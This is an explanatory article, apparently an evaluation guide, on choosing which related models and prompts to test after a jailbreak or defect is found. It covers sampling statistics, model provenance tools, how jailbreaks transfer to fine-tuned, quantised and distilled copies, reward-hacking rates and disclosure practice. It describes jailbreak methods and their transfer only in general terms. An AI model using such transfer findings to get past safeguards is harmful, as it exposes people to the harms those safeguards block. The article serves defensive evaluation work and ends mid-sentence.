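# Choosing what to test in a model family after a defect or jailbreak is found

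## What does an evaluator need to find out after a model fails?

Follow-up testing begins after someone finds a flaw in an AI model. The first finding is usually that one model, reached through one service, gave one bad answer to one prompt. Developers, customers and governments need to know how often the flaw appears and which related models share it. They sometimes act before anyone has measured either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an example, in which a government order over one jailbreak led the company to switch Claude Fable 5 off for every customer.

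Evaluators can't test every prompt on every related model, so after finding a flaw they choose a follow-up sample, a set of tests to learn how often and how widely the flaw occurs. How they choose it determines which conclusions the results can support.

### Models, flaws and what to call them

A model family is a group of models that descend from one base model or share most of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or training. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one such family. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* describes Mythos 5 as the less restricted version of the same base model.

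A variant is a family member that has its own weights. It may be a fine-tuned copy, trained further on new data; a distilled model, trained on a larger model's outputs; a merge of several models; or a published quantised copy, with weights rounded so that it needs fewer resources to run. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo is a quantised variant of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

A deployment is a model as served to users, together with its host, filters, tools, settings and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Fable 5 on Anthropic's platform and Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud are separate deployments, and they could behave differently even with identical weights.

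A defect is a repeatable unwanted behaviour of a model, whether or not anyone tried to provoke it. Reward hacking is a clear example, in which the model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The safety start-up Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking on 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates, including 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

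A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Kumari's *Explained* gives the familiar example of a user asking the model to play a character exempt from the usual rules. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit FAR.AI, lists safeguards that include training the model to refuse, filters that screen requests and replies, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before a reply goes out.

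A jailbreak is universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, though organisations draw the line differently. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, grades a jailbreak's scope from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a zero means the technique works for only one action or target, and a three means it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. Because FAR.AI measures the success rate within a domain and the Forum counts categories, a technique could pass either test and fail the other. An evaluator who reports a "universal" jailbreak therefore has to state which test it passed.

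### An example: one base model, forty variants

Suppose 40 variants descend from one base model. The developer released 4 of them, and other people made the remaining 36. Three hosts, each with its own filters and settings, serve the developer's flagship variant to customers. A tester has just jailbroken the flagship through one of these hosts.

If each of the other 39 variants has a single host, the family has 42 deployments. Running 264 prompts ten times on each would take 110,880 runs. A well-funded project could manage that (FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models), but an evaluator with a few days probably could not. The 264 prompts are also only a small selection of what a user might ask.

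The evaluator needs to find out whether the failure recurs, how often it happens, how far it spreads, and whether the developer's fix holds. No single set of tests works well for all four questions. The table shows one way to use 300 runs for each.

| Question | A sample of 300 runs | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the failure recur? | The original prompt, 300 times, on the same deployment | That prompt on that deployment |
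| How often does it happen? | 300 prompts drawn at random from a list, once each, on the same deployment | The average over the list |
| How far does it spread? | 10 variants drawn at random, 30 prompts on each | The family, roughly; each variant, poorly |
| Does the fix hold? | 300 held-out prompts, once each, on the repaired deployment | Prompts that the repair team never saw |

A failure may not recur, because a model's output usually involves chance. Kumari points out that a prompt that fails to get past a safeguard once may produce a different result when repeated. Just as important here, a prompt that worked once may rarely work again.

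An evaluator can measure a jailbreak's spread across requests and across models. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity covers spread across requests, meaning how many distinct targets, tasks or attack types one technique works on. *Quantifying the Unruly*, from the bug-bounty programme 0DIN, also covers spread across models. Its formula includes the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects that a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors scores 0.6 for vendor share. These shares depend heavily on what the evaluator chose to test. If the evaluator in the example tests only the developer's own 4 variants and all of them fail, the share of models affected is 100%, even though the other 36 remain unexamined.

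Testing a fix requires held-out prompts, which nobody used to find failures or make the repair. The developer probably built the repair around the prompt the tester reported, so rerunning that prompt mostly checks that the developer did the work.

### What there is to sample, and from which list

The table covers variation in models, prompts, deployments and repeated runs. For the first three, the evaluator needs a sampling frame, which is the list from which the evaluator draws the sample. Repeated runs have no such list because the evaluator can always do another run. A stratum is a group within the frame that the evaluator samples separately, usually because its members may behave differently from the rest. In the example, the developer's 4 variants could form one stratum and the 36 made by others could form another.

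To build a sampling frame of models for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) started with the catalogue of open-weight chat models (models whose weights anyone can download) at the hosting company Together AI. They removed models below one billion parameters, third-party repackagings, duplicate quantised copies and close relatives from the same vendor. They split the rest into two strata, up to 31 billion parameters and above, and selected the most downloaded models in each, with at most one per vendor. This gave them ten models, but two dropped out when the host changed its offering, leaving three smaller models and five larger ones.

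The effect of jailbreak prompts differed by model size. Across all eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% on jailbreak prompts, an average increase of 7.57 percentage points. For the three smaller models, the average increase was about 21 points. If every model counts equally, the average change for the five larger ones must have been close to zero, so the overall figure describes neither group. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between the sizes as tentative because three models are very few.

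After a failure, an evaluator needs to test the repackagings, quantised copies and close relatives that the benchmark left out, because they may have inherited the flaw. Leaving them out makes sense for a comparison across the market. Model names don't reliably show which models are related. The benchmark's rules barred any model that had helped to build the attacks, but one attack had used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and a quantised copy of that model was on the panel under its "Turbo" name. The team noticed only after the runs. They kept the model, warned that its result may look worse than it should, and plan to match models by their saved weights in the next version.

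### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

An evaluator searching for failures can look wherever they seem likely, follow hunches, and drop an approach as soon as it stops being useful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the result an "existence proof" because it shows that a failure is possible and what it looks like. But to estimate the failure rate, the evaluator needs a sample in which every item in the sampling frame had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

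FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models, according to its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert-guided attacks yielded 385 and 231. If each attack counts at most once, the success rates for Grok are 6.3% and 77%. Pooling them gives about 30%, but that figure depends on how many attacks of each kind FAR.AI chose to run. With 500 random and 1,000 expert-guided attacks at the same success rates, the pooled figure for the same model would have been about 53%.

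The expert-guided attacks were much more effective at finding failures than the random ones. But only the random attacks can be used to estimate a failure rate, and that rate applies to the mix of attacks that FAR.AI's software assembles from about 60 public techniques. Nobody knows how closely that mix resembles what attackers try.

Models need not all have the same chance of being selected for testing, provided the evaluator knows each one's chance. Suppose a family has 40 variants, 4 of them from the developer. The evaluator tests those 4 and a random 9 of the other 36, and finds that all 4 of the developer's variants and 3 of the 9 others are vulnerable. That is 7 of the 13 tested models, or 54%. But each of the 9 represents 4 variants, so the estimate for the family is 4 + (3 × 4) = 16 of 40, or 40%. If the evaluator had picked the 9 because they looked weak, this correction would not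 be possible.

Much published testing falls somewhere between search and estimation. Maple and colleagues started from a public set of about 12,000 prompts and tried them on 12 models. In each of the benchmark's 11 hazard categories, they kept the prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely, ranked these by how many models had answered safely, and had two reviewers choose 24 from the top 75. This gave them prompts on which a jailbreak could turn safe answers into unsafe ones. However, the 11.08% baseline applies only to those 264 prompts and is not an estimate for the full 12,000. It could be too high or too low for the full set, because the first filter favours prompts that provoke unsafe answers and the ranking favours prompts that most models answer safely.

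### The arithmetic of a failure rate

A failure rate is the share of runs in which the flaw appears, for a stated model, set of prompts and deployment. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the observed share as an estimate of an underlying probability. They show that this probability is defined only once the tester has fixed the distribution of harmful requests, the test conditions (including the system's settings) and the rule for what counts as success.

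Once these are fixed, the simplest model is the binomial. If each of *n* independent runs fails with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* failures is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The natural estimate of *p* is *k*/*n*, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

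A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. For moderate rates and large samples, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a close approximation. If a model fails 30 of 300 runs, the estimated failure rate is 10% and the interval is 6.6% to 13.4%. If it fails 3 of 30 runs, the estimate is also 10%, but the approximation is poor (its lower end is below zero), and an exact calculation from the binomial formula gives roughly 2% to 27%.

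When no run fails, the estimate is zero and the standard error formula also gives zero, so it can't show how uncertain the estimate is. The evaluator can instead calculate a 95% upper bound on *p*, which is the value of *p* that would give a clean result only 5% of the time. The chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. With no failures, the upper bound is near 1% after 300 independent runs and near 10% after 30.

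None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was a universal jailbreak, so the rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of universal jailbreaks among attacks assembled that way. The 500 expert-guided attacks also found none, which is reassuring, but they cannot tighten the bound because nobody knows what population they represent. FAR.AI says that a model with no universal jailbreak in its tests "is not certified secure".

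All of this supposes that someone can tell a failure when it occurs. The judge is often another AI model, and it makes mistakes in both directions. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected observed rate as

(true positive rate × *p*) + (false positive rate × (1 − *p*)),

where the true positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge catches and the false positive rate the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge errs in a different pattern on each. False alarms do the most damage when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will report about 6 failures in 300 runs of a model that never failed. Maple and colleagues found that their own AI judges tended to label safe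 responses unsafe, so an evaluator has good reason to read the flagged answers before extending the sample.

The tester has one success against the flagship. If the tester had chosen the prompt beforehand and run it once, that success would rule out only failure rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. If the success came from a long search, it does not rule out even those rates. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a published method that drew 392 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as broken if the best response succeeded. A prompt that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The evaluator therefore has to ask the tester how many attempts preceded the success, then rerun the prompt and count only the new runs.

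## Which other models should be tested?

If the flagship's failure recurs, the evaluator in the example has 39 other variants to consider and perhaps time to test a dozen. To choose them, the evaluator needs a list of candidates and a rule for picking from it. The list will have gaps because nobody keeps complete records of which models descend from which.

### Building the list of candidates

Testing should start with the flawed model's ancestors, such as the base model it was built from. If the base model has the same defect, the defect predates the later training, and every other model built from that base may have it too. Jailbreaks are harder to trace this way, because a base model that never learned to refuse has no safeguard to bypass.

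Siblings are models made from the same parent. Successors are the developer's later models, which may reuse the same weights or training data. An unreleased successor is especially worth testing because the developer can fix it before anyone uses it. Other people's derivatives include fine-tuned, merged and quantised copies. A popular open-weight model can have far more of these than the developer has releases.

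The evaluator should also test some unrelated models for comparison. If the prompt works equally well on models from four other developers, the flaw probably isn't specific to the family. The evaluator should then test fewer distantly related models and more models from other developers.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives. Only 18 were made directly from the base model, 13 by quantisation and five by fine-tuning. The other 128 descended from two of the fine-tuned models, so testing only the direct derivatives would have missed most of the family.

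Distant descendants matter less if the evaluator cares mainly about how widely models are used. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of derivation from the original.

### Why the list is incomplete

Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders can name a model's parent in a metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. Some of the others have no parent, but nobody knows how many. Even the incomplete links in their data put about 17,500 models in the family of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

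Studies of the recorded links also leave out some relatives. Laufer and colleagues treat different sizes of one release as separate families, so their tree for Qwen1.5-1.8B does not include Qwen1.5-0.5B. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) identifies families by name, so it can miss derivatives with new names.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) estimates that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Alibaba's Qwen models. It counts only derivatives with a listed parent model and more than five downloads. It also excludes copies repackaged as GGUF or MLX, two formats for running models on one's own machine, because they would inflate the count of fine-tuned models. Excluding them makes sense for measuring popularity, but if a flaw were found in a Qwen model, its repackaged copies would be among the most likely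 to share it.

Searching by task label loses more candidates. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) excludes models without a task label, about half of its dataset, on the grounds that most of them are experimental or inactive. Laufer and colleagues found that the task labels differ in 23% of recorded parent-child pairs, so a search for the parent's label would miss those children.

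The evaluator may also know little about the models that do appear on the list. A derivative's model card, the page that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's. Estimates of how many models have a card conflict. Laufer and colleagues report that 67% have one, while Horwitz and colleagues report that more than 60% have none.

### Finding undeclared relatives

An evaluator who can download the models' weights can compare them to look for undeclared relatives. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's, while models trained separately from scratch do not have similar weights.

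Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool, also called modelDNA, that compares a sample of weights from the same positions in two models. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match in direction, a quantised copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its full-precision parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. For a model that size, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes.

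They tested the tool on 15 public models with well-documented parentage, comparing each with 8 possible ancestors. It identified all 13 true parents and made no false matches among the other 107 pairs. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample. Even if those 13 had been chosen at random, a tool that misses a fifth of all parents could have identified every one of them.

Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold for declaring a match at a probability of 0.90, because they consider a false accusation of copying the worst error the tool could make. In follow-up testing, missing a relative is worse, because it goes untested, while wrongly including a model only leads to a few unnecessary tests. The evaluator should therefore also include models that score between 0.50 and 0.90, which the tool reports as suggestive but not conclusive.

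Comparing weights does not help find distilled models, which need not share any weights with their teacher. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, report a method that perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantised descendants from other models on their benchmarks, but grouped distilled models with the unrelated ones. That grouping is correct for detecting copied weights, but a distilled model may still have learned the flaw from its teacher.

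The evaluator can look for distilled relatives by comparing outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint that takes 250 runs per model and works even when models share no weights. The resulting map shows which models behave alike, and the evaluator can use it to choose pairs to examine more closely.

In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) offer a method with a stated error rate for identifying a model's likely ancestors. They give the model and a pool of candidate ancestors the same unfinished sentences and measure how much each candidate's next words differ from the model's. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they move it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest until no candidate passes. With 2 true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged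 2.1 models. The tests covered models of up to 3 billion parameters, so the method's performance on much larger ones is uncertain.

An evaluator can also use such methods to sort models into groups and sample each group separately. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes models of independent origin, models from the same series and models with a shared base.

### Testing the most exposed models

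The simplest rule is to always test the variants that would do the most harm if they shared the flaw. These may have the most users, the most dangerous capabilities or the weakest additional safeguards. An evaluator who chose variants at random might never test the developer's second most popular model.

Exposure is difficult to measure, though. Lambert and Brand rank Meta's Llama models second to Qwen in cumulative downloads, with 476 million by March 2026. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Llama's share of the text processed by the ten most used open models fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero in January 2026. Whether an evaluator includes Llama therefore depends on whether they rank models by downloads or by recent OpenRouter use.

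Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Usage records from the hosts are a better guide, if the evaluator has them.

Testing only the most exposed variants can't show how common the flaw is in the rest of the family. The evaluator needs to test a random sample of the other variants to estimate that.

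### Drawing at random: how many variants are enough?

Suppose 8 of the 40 variants have the flaw and the evaluator tests 12 at random. For now, assume that testing an affected variant always reveals the flaw. There are C(40, 12) ways to choose 12 variants from 40, and C(32, 12) of them include only unaffected ones. The chance of finding no affected variant is therefore

C(32, 12) / C(40, 12) ≈ 0.040,

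which leaves a 96% chance of finding at least one. This is a finite-population calculation: the evaluator never tests the same variant twice, so each clean result makes the next variant slightly more likely to be an affected one.

The sample needed grows quickly as the flaw becomes rarer. If only 2 of the 40 variants are affected, a random sample of 12 will include at least one of them about half the time, and the evaluator must test 31 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

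| Affected variants, out of 40 | Chance that a random 12 include at least one | Variants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | 12 |
| 4 | 78% | 21 |
| 2 | 52% | 31 |
| 1 | 30% | 38 |

If all 12 variants pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 7 of the 40 are affected. The evaluator can't rule out 7, because a random sample of 12 would miss all 7 affected variants about 6% of the time.

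For a given share of affected models, the sample needed grows much more slowly than the family. If 5% of the 17,500 models in the Mistral-7B family had a flaw, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected model. That sample is less than twice as large as the one in the example, although the family is more than 400 times as large. Getting a complete list of the 17,500 models to sample from would be the harder part.

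These figures are too optimistic if a test can miss the flaw. If testing an affected variant reveals the flaw only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one of the 8 falls from 96% to about 91%. The evaluator can recover some of the loss by running more prompts on each variant, but would then test fewer variants.

Choosing some variants in advance also leaves fewer tests for randomly drawn ones. Suppose the evaluator tests the developer's 4 variants and a random 8 of the other 36, rather than a random 12 of all 40. If 8 variants are affected and all are among the 36, the chance of finding at least one falls from 96% to 90%. If only 2 are affected and both are among the 36, it falls from 52% to 40%. The lower chance is often worth accepting, because a flaw in one of the developer's own variants would probably reach far more users.

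The evaluator can divide the 36 models into strata by the method used to make them. Suppose 6 are merges. A random sample of 8 would include no merges about 19% of the time, so the evaluator may prefer to reserve two draws for them. The evaluator then has to weight the results, as before, to estimate the share of the whole family that is affected.

### Covering combinations of features

Some flaws may appear only when a model has two particular features. For example, a fine-tuned model might refuse harmful requests at full precision but answer them once quantised. A random sample could easily miss such a flaw if few variants have both features.

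Software engineers have a similar problem with product lines, which are families of programs built from a shared set of optional features. Ten on-or-off features allow 1,024 programs, too many to test thoroughly. Engineers often choose a small sample in which every pair of features occurs in every combination: both on, both off, and each on without the other.

A table that achieves this is a covering array. It has a column for each feature and a row for each item to test. In an array of strength *t*, any *t* columns contain every possible combination of values in at least one row. For four yes-or-no features, five models are enough to cover every pair:

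| Model | Quantised | Fine-tuned | Merged | Accepts images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If a flaw appears whenever a model is both quantised and fine-tuned, models D and E will have it. Testing all 16 combinations would also find it, but would require more than three times as many models. The difference grows with the number of features. With ten yes-or-no features, six models are enough to cover every pair.

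The guarantee applies only to pairs of features. None of the five models would have a flaw that requires a model to be quantised, fine-tuned, merged and able to accept images. Covering every combination of three features takes eight models, and covering every combination of all four takes 16.

An engineer testing a software product line can usually build any valid combination of features, but an evaluator testing a model family depends largely on the models that people have already made. If nobody has published a quantised copy of a fine-tuned model, the evaluator can make one from the open weights. Producing a missing fine-tuned or merged model takes more work, and the result may not resemble anything people use.

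A covering array gives rare and common combinations of features equal weight, so it cannot show what share of the family is affected. For a first follow-up, it is usually better to test the most exposed variants and draw the rest at random within strata, since this can both find failures and estimate how widespread they are. A covering array is more useful once the evaluator suspects that the flaw depends on a combination of features and has reliable records of which variants have those features.

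### Why benchmark rules leave out close relatives

For the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, Maple and colleagues chose the most downloaded models in each size class, with at most one per vendor. They counted Hugging Face downloads over the previous month and aimed for five models per class. If a class had too few vendors, its spare places could go to the other class.

The procedure's main strength is that anyone with the same catalogue and download figures could repeat it. Maple and colleagues say that researchers building other jailbreak benchmarks mostly choose models for convenience, by precedent or to suit a particular experiment. Their final panel had eight models from seven vendors, including two from Google, one in each size class.

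Applied to the family of 40, the same rules would admit at most one of the developer's 4 variants in each size class, and none of the repackagings or duplicate quantised copies. Near-duplicates would use up places in a benchmark, but a follow-up needs them, so the evaluator should change most of the rules:

| Rule in the benchmark | Use in a follow-up |
|---|---|
| Leave out base models | Test the base model, to see whether a defect predates later training |
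| Leave out repackagings and duplicate quantised copies | Put them in a stratum of their own |
| Take one model per vendor in each size class | Drop the limit, since one vendor may have made many of the candidates |
| Rank by last month's downloads | Use the ranking to choose the most exposed models, and draw the rest at random |
| Leave out models that helped to build the attacks | Test them, but report them separately because the attack may suit them unusually well |

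The benchmark's original rules remain useful for choosing unrelated comparators, where the evaluator wants a spread of vendors and no near-duplicates.

### Who can run the tests

A developer can test a model's unreleased successors, internal versions and withdrawn models. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model. Outside researchers can test closed models only by sending requests to public endpoints. They can't inspect the weights, and they may not know which siblings the developer keeps private. Horwitz and colleagues point out that companies and research laboratories hold many more models than the public repositories do.

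Outside researchers may also lack permission to test models they can access. Maple and colleagues left closed models out of their benchmark partly because the hosts' terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) add that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies and that legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

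### Telling other developers

When a researcher can't test another company's models, the next best step is to tell that company about the flaw so that it can test them itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found few good ways to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements that do not clearly allow them to report the same jailbreak to a second company. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

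Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend this approach to other kinds of harm, and want every non-disclosure agreement to allow reports to governments and other affected developers. They also want developers to use the Frontier Model Forum's existing information-sharing agreement more fully.

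Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade their severity, notify all affected developers at once and give them a limited time to fix the problem before publication. It would be patterned on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the Center's process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

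Google objects that disclosure programmes are a poor fit for jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if fixes take a long time, a warning would let another developer test its own models and restrict access to the affected ones in the meantime. The stronger reason for caution is that a leaked report could help attackers before anyone has a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, so they would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

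A clearinghouse for developers would help less with open-weight families. In the example, other people made 36 of the 40 variants, and the original developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. Hugging Face could warn everyone who listed the flawed model as a parent, but the warning would not reach those who left the parent field blank.

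## How much does one model's failure say about models that share its weights?

When a model fails, its close relatives are more likely to fail in the same way. How much more likely depends on what the models share and what training each has had since. The evaluator in the example can't test every variant, so they must also use the results to judge the untested ones.

### Why related models fail together

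A fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to its parent's, so the copy keeps most of what the parent learned, including the parent's defects and the gaps in its safeguards.

Models trained separately can also fail in the same way. A developer may train two models from scratch on mostly the same text, then use the same examples to teach both to refuse harmful requests. If all the examples are in English, both models may be easier to jailbreak in Welsh.

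Later training can remove a flaw, hide it or add a new one. It hides a flaw if the model learns to refuse the requests in the training examples but still answers reworded versions. It adds a flaw if it weakens the parent model's refusals, which even harmless training data can do. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained several models on answers to harmless questions and mixed in about 5,000 refusals to preserve the models' safeguards.

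### Jailbreaks that carry over to fine-tuned copies

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how often fine-tuned models share their parents' vulnerabilities. They made five fine-tuned copies of each of eight safety-trained chat models, using general instruction, coding and mathematics data. They used a standard automated method to write jailbreak prompts for 100 harmful requests on each parent, and ran the prompts on the copies.

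The share of prompts that broke both parent and copy ranged from 9.4% for copies of Llama 2 13B to 39.6% for copies of Baichuan 2 7B. Prompts written on an unrelated model generally did worse.

These rates understate how well a parent's failure predicts a copy's, because the total includes prompts that never worked on the parent. Suppose 60 of 100 prompts break the parent, and 24 of those also break the copy. The rate by this measure is 24%, but a prompt that broke the parent has a 40% chance of breaking the copy. The evaluator in the example starts with a prompt that works on the flagship, so 40% is the relevant figure.

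Tan and colleagues also designed a method to produce prompts that would carry over. Its average success rates ranged from 62.6% to 89.0%. An evaluator who tries only the original prompt on the siblings may therefore greatly underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

Most changes to the copies made little difference to this second method. Quantising them raised or lowered its success rate by at most six percentage points. Further training on human preferences lowered it by 5 to 13 points. In four of the families, Tan and colleagues also added refusal examples to the fine-tuning data, which lowered it by 3 to 16 points. In these experiments, later training weakened the inherited vulnerability but rarely came close to removing it.

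The copies refused nearly all of the same 100 requests when asked plainly. An evaluator who tested only plain requests would have concluded they were safe.

The results may not hold for variants that have changed more, since each copy was trained for only one pass through its fine-tuning data. A variant with months of additional training could have much less in common with its parent. The main comparison also included no parent with more than 13 billion parameters.

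Unrelated models can fail in the same way, so a shared failure doesn't prove that a model inherited the flaw. The method designed for transfer often succeeded more than 60% of the time on copies of unrelated parents. Prompts written on Qwen 7B even worked better on copies of a DeepSeek model than on copies of Qwen 7B itself. The follow-up sample therefore needs some unrelated models for comparison.

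### Similarities across sizes and generations

Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, compared 12 models on 300 harmful objectives in ten categories, using five styles of conversation. They profiled each model by its failure rate for each combination of style and category. The correlation between the profiles of the two GPT models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, was around 0.9 for most combinations, and the correlations among the three Gemini models were above 0.9 for most.

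Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B also had similar profiles. They differ in size, so they can't have the same weights, and the similarity probably comes from their shared design, data and safety training. The similarity did not extend to the next generation. The most effective style of conversation succeeded on 66% of objectives for Llama 2 7B and 59% for Llama 2 13B, but 76% for the newer 8B model.

A correlation of 0.9 between two models' profiles means that their failure rates vary similarly across categories, not that they share 90% of their jailbreaks or fail equally often. If one model fails 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three categories and another fails 40%, 50% and 60%, their profiles have a correlation of 1. One sibling's profile can help an evaluator decide which categories to test first on another, but it can't replace the test, because the other sibling may fail much more or less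 often overall.

A jailbreak for one release can also work on the next. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged 100% of the time in every domain tested.

Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the safeguards failed to address a publicly known vulnerability. Their finding is a good reason to run every known jailbreak on a successor before release. It is weaker evidence that V4-Pro inherited a specific flaw, because they do not establish that V4-Pro reuses V3.2's weights, and their test included no models from other developers. Two other techniques succeeded 99.6% of the time, so V4-Pro may have been so easy to jailbreak that almost any public technique would have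 worked.

### Flaws shared without shared weights

Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict which models share jailbreaks. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts internally, by checking whether both models place the same prompts close together.

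The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair with high similarity had weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer. High similarity is therefore a reason to expect a shared flaw, but models with low similarity may share one too. Measuring similarity requires access to the models' internal activations, so outsiders cannot do it for closed models.

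Angell and colleagues then tested whether distillation makes models share more jailbreaks. They trained three student models only on answers that teachers from other model families gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. Even so, each student became more similar to its teacher, and jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. A model distilled only from harmless answers may therefore still have some of its teacher's weaknesses.

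Training data can also carry traits that a reader would not find in it. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up such a trait from its teacher's outputs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, who prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers sometimes said their favourite animal was the cat.

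*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found a similar effect with ordinary prose. A teacher model instructed to love a particular animal paraphrased texts, and training a student on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal. A developer therefore can't rule out a defect in a distilled model just by reading its training data.

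A student model may not end up with the same trait as its teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can raise the probability of a different trait in the student by more than it raises the probability of the same trait. If the flagship has a defect, an evaluator who checks a distilled sibling only for that defect could miss a different one that came from the same training.

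It is uncertain how often subliminal learning matters in practice. Many experiments test harmless preferences, and researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, sibling models fine-tuned in other ways would be at less risk.

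### How many independent models is a family worth?

Suppose the evaluator tests 12 siblings, finds that most fail, and wants to conclude that chat models in general have the flaw. Twelve siblings provide much less evidence for this than 12 unrelated models would, because the siblings' failures may all have the same cause.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For *n* models in equal clusters (here, families), it is

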